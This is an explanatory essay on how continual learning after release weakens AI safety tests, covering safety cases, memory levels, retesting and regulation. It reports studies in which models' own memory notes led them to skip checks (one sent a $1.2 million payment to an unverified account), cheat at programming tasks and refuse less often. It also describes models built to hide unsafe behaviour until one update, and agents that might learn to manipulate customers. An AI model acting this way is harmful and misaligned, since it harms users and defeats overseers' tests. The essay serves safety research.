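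Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August, has changed his forecast the most. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, or 2030 at the earliest. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he estimated two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He grew more confident partly because of progress with agents. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

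In April, between the first and last of these forecasts, Hassabis said AI systems still lacked continual learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning. Tom's Guide reports that he considers solving these problems essential for AGI. If he still held that view in October, his new forecast implies that researchers will solve continual learning by 2028 or 2029.

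## What safety tests show when a system keeps learning

If a system can learn skills it lacks, a safety claim based on a missing skill holds only as long as the system lacks that skill. Developers rely on such claims when they test a model for dangerous skills and treat its failures as a reason to release it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an inability argument. It is meant to prove that a model couldn't perform a dangerous action even if it was motivated to and nothing else prevented it. A 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, since replaced, allowed release under ordinary safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for danger.

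### From a missing skill to a safe release

The reasoning has five steps:

1. The model failed at test tasks that require a dangerous skill.
2. It was performing as well as it could, so it lacks the skill.
3. The system that people will use has the same abilities as the one tested.
4. A particular harm can't happen without the skill.
5. The system is therefore safe to release, as far as that harm is concerned.

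Step 3 is reasonable for a frozen model with no memory until the developer changes something, but a test of a system that learns in use shows only what the system couldn't do that day. In the earlier example, the efficient learner closed its gap with 50 minutes of practice and a day of consolidation, so a report that it lacked the skill could be out of date by the time someone reads it. The faster a system learns, the less time a safety margin provides.

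*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to writing arguments that a system is safe, includes a sample argument that assumes nobody will modify the system in a way that lets it use its capabilities to cause serious harm. If the system modifies itself by learning, the developer has to show that the learning won't have this effect. Another sample claims that the system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". This claim would cover learning, but it is much harder to establish because the evidence has to cover every version the system could become.

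Outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's case that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that it was unclear exactly what counted as the tested system, and how that system might differ in use once it had tools and accumulated context.

The limits on learning apply to dangerous skills too. A system with no laboratory can't practise growing a virus, however efficiently it learns. But it can practise breaking into computers, because it can attempt an attack thousands of times and see at once whether it worked. Learning after release therefore makes earlier safety tests a weaker guide to what a system can do, especially for skills with quick, plentiful feedback.

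### Three levels of continual learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of continual learning by what changes. It excludes new releases and one-off fine-tuning by customers, because then a person decides to change the system.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | Start a new session |
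| Storage-based | Notes, files and other external memory | Across sessions | Delete the entries |
| Parameter-based | The model's weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions | Restore an earlier copy |

In-context learning is the easiest kind to test because an evaluator can reproduce a long session before release, but a short test may still mislead. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that three open models nearly always responded safely to the first message of a conversation with a harmful aim, but that the rate of safe responses fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. This effect doesn't carry over to the next user, who starts with the original model.

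External memory can carry a skill into later sessions and to other agents. In the banking tests described earlier, Mistral Large solved nearly four times as many tasks when it could read a stronger model's rules. An evaluator who tested it only without the rules would have badly underestimated what it could do with them. But the weights were the same in both cases, so the evaluator could have tested the model with the rules and then deleted them.

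Changes to the weights are harder to inspect and, as with the sleep method, harder to reverse selectively. Restoring an old copy removes them, but it also erases everything useful the system has learned since. Fazl Barez points out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights that learning changes, and nothing protects it.

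Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety, according to research cited in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the damage compounds when a developer adapts a model to several fields in turn. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of two small Qwen models every 10 steps for 200 steps as the models trained on coding problems they had set themselves. The share of safe answers trended downwards. At least one of the two was a base model, which has had little training in refusing requests, so the result doesn't show how quickly a finished product's safety would decline.

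### Harmful lessons from harmless work

Memory can also change which requests a model refuses. Shao and colleagues had a large Qwen coding agent do three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and summarise the strategies that worked. With the summaries in its context window, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Its rate of producing harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it seems to have neither refused nor succeeded.

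*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied how a single remark can cause this kind of change. Claude models did small programming chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The model then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

The researchers then loaded the note into a new session and gave the model a simulated task with much higher stakes, where a check would have revealed a problem. In one case, it sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of runs and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the set of tasks.

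Part of the problem was that the models wrote overly broad notes. When 599 notes were compared with the users' instructions, 93% were rated as broader than what the user had said. One of Sonnet's notes recorded that the user didn't want to confirm actions at all. But giving the models the full transcript instead, which showed exactly which chore the user had been talking about, also raised the rate of unsafe actions, to between 10% and 60%. How broad a note looked didn't consistently predict how unsafe the model would be, so an overseer can't rely on reading the notes to judge how safely a model will act.

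The same thing happened with feedback on users' work. When Opus 4.7 had notes from conversations in which users had suffered because somebody let errors through, it reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without the notes.

These experiments don't show how often memory causes harm in ordinary use, because the researchers chose later tasks to which the notes shouldn't have applied and loaded the notes every time. The effect also varied between models. In a test of cheating at programming, notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 29% to 74% but hardly affected Claude Fable 5. Still, the models took a lasting lesson from very little experience, as the keystone claim requires of a learner. They then applied it far too widely, which is the weakness in generalisation that Sutskever worries about.

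### How to test a system that changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing a system repeatedly as it learns. Each time, they would measure its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse a request or answer honestly). Ideally, these tests would run after every change, but that is impractical if the system adapts separately to each user. With a million users, one change per user per day and an hour of tests per change, testing would take a million hours a day.

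Their alternative starts in a sandbox, a controlled setting where copies of the system learn over many sessions. Evaluators can script the experience, simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own activities. At regular intervals they pause its learning and run the tests. Without the pause, the system could learn from the tests, and Barez warns that it might learn to pass them without becoming safe.

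The test results should show how likely ordinary use is to make the system dangerous, how easily an attacker could make it dangerous, and how far its abilities could grow. Evaluators could also use them to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change from its current state and the experience it is about to have.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, did a simple version of this for external memory. They let office assistants build up memory from routine messages, saved copies of the memory at several points and asked the same questions with each copy. They also asked every question with no memory, and attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the answer without memory was safe and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored.

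Tests need a comparison without memory because violations can also rise when the work changes. An agent processing 1,867 emails from an Enron mailbox accumulated violations even without memory, as the company neared collapse and its emails grew more sensitive. When the questions were held fixed, the rate of violations caused by memory still tended to rise as memory grew. In one example, an assistant had summarised two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, as a range. It then told a third employee that he would receive £20,000, which nobody had authorised.

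Rates were highest on questions chosen because at least one memory design had failed on them in a pilot. Rates on randomly chosen questions were lower but showed the same upward trend.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the same ability before the system learns something, right afterwards, and after a later update. A single score at the end of a long trial can't show whether an ability appeared, vanished and came back. Some evaluators have begun to look at such changes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes tests of agents that store their past successes and collect new tools.

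Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways their proposal could fail. A tiny difference in experience might grow until two copies behave quite differently, just as small disturbances make long-range weather forecasts unreliable. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the sandbox. Evaluators can prove a danger exists by finding one bad path, but they can't rule it out by finding only good ones. If 300 randomly chosen paths all turn out well, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% go badly, but only for experience like that in the sandbox. Nobody yet knows how serious either problem is for real systems, which is one reason the researchers want testing to start with today's memory features.

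### Models that fail after one update

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (ICML 2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues proved a limit on black-box tests, which examine only a model's answers. They called a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a forbidden list, and asked whether it would stay aligned after a single update to its weights.

According to one theorem, passing every test before an update doesn't guarantee that a model will stay aligned after it. Even an evaluator who could ask unlimited questions couldn't tell a model that would stay aligned from one that wouldn't. This is because an update changes a model's weights, and two models with different weights can give identical answers now and different ones after the same update. According to a second theorem, the amount of forbidden behaviour a model can hide in this way has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to its spare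 weights.

To show that this can happen in language models, the researchers built fragile versions of two small open models, then updated them once on harmless examples. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2, which has about 3 billion weights.

| Test | Ordinary model, before | Ordinary model, after | Fragile model, before | Fragile model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% |
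| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% |
| Score on private facts it should withhold | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The fragile model looked about as safe as the ordinary one until the update. It scored low on trivia afterwards because the researchers had built it to start giving dishonest answers.

The ordinary models barely changed, and they are better evidence about ordinary updates than the fragile models, which were designed to fail. Even the fragile models' failure depended on the kind of update. The fragile Llama model still responded safely to 92.3% of the harmful requests after an update on maths problems. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that standard training commonly produces such models, but they think milder forms, which take many updates to appear, may arise naturally.

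Like the no-free-lunch results, the theorem describes what is possible, not what is typical. It matters most to a company that adapts a model from a source it doesn't trust, because tests before the adaptation can't rule out a hidden fault. For a developer updating its own model, gradual weakening is a worry with more evidence behind it. Testing again after the update helps in both cases, and the same tests exposed the fragile models.

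### How learning might change a system's goals

Before release, developers choose what a model trains on and can remove material that teaches bad habits, but a system that learns on the job trains on whatever the job provides. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an AI system rewarded for closing sales might similarly learn to manipulate customers, though nobody asked it to. Barez gives a less obvious example, in which users object when a coding assistant refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to comply when users object.

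A system might also revise its goals by thinking about them. An agent on a long project has to judge whether each intermediate aim is worth pursuing, and it might also question the aims its developer gave it. It might then try to reduce its values to one principle, as some people do when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. The result could be admirable, such as greater concern for animals, or it could be monstrous. A chatbot without memory loses such conclusions when the session ends, but a system that keeps learning could store them and act on them later.

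Researchers disagree about how likely this is. An agent can get better at achieving a goal without evaluating whether the goal is worthwhile, and developers could train it not to question its instructions.

Shared memory could spread a change in values from one copy to many. Patel's idea that copies could pool what they learn relies on this shared memory, which would spread a bad habit as readily as a useful skill. Values that favour influencing future copies would have an advantage in spreading, because an agent that held them would have a reason to pass them on. *The Memory Trap* shows that a note can change a model's later behaviour, but a careless habit is very different from a lasting goal of gaining influence.

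Continual learning could also make systems safer. If an agent misbehaves in a situation its developer hadn't foreseen, the developer could correct it within days instead of waiting for the next model. If the agent keeps readable notes, overseers could inspect them as well as its actions, though they couldn't rely on the notes alone. An honest agent that remembered what it had done could also explain its decisions better. But it is unclear whether a method that teaches skills well would teach values equally well.

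### Whether anyone has to retest

Some of these problems are manageable if updates are slow, logged and reversible. A developer that updates one shared model every week can run the same safety tests on each version, check the log for the cause of any decline, and go back to the last good copy. Cursor already tests each new version of Composer before release, several times a day, although the tests it describes mainly concern the quality of Composer's work.

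The developer would have to compare each version with the one that first passed, as well as with last week's. If it compared each version only with last week's and accepted a loss of half a point each time, a model could lose 26 points in a year without ever failing. Retesting also makes consolidating a skill take longer, which reduces the speed that makes continual learning attractive.

A million personal versions of a system would need a safety check that takes less work than fully testing each one. Barez suggests limiting how far a system may drift from its tested state, with an automatic retest if it drifts further. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers stop a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, and pause or reverse its learning when a monitor detects a problem. These measures would be voluntary unless someone required them.

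Developers' own rules only partly cover changes to a system after it has been tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework as saying that an assessment of safeguards could take account of "capability improvements after the risk assessment". The developer also says it "may" test more often if progress is using up its safety margin. Neither statement requires it to retest a system after an update.

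Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Its current policy, in force since July 2026, relies on risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports set out the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models, and an outside party reviews a report if it concerns a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly. A report can cover what a system has learned since the last one, but that doesn't mean every update has been tested.

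Barez says that current approaches to regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, assume a clear line between development and deployment. The Act does, however, have a rule for systems that keep learning. As adopted in 2024, it requires a new assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, but changes that the system makes by learning don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment.
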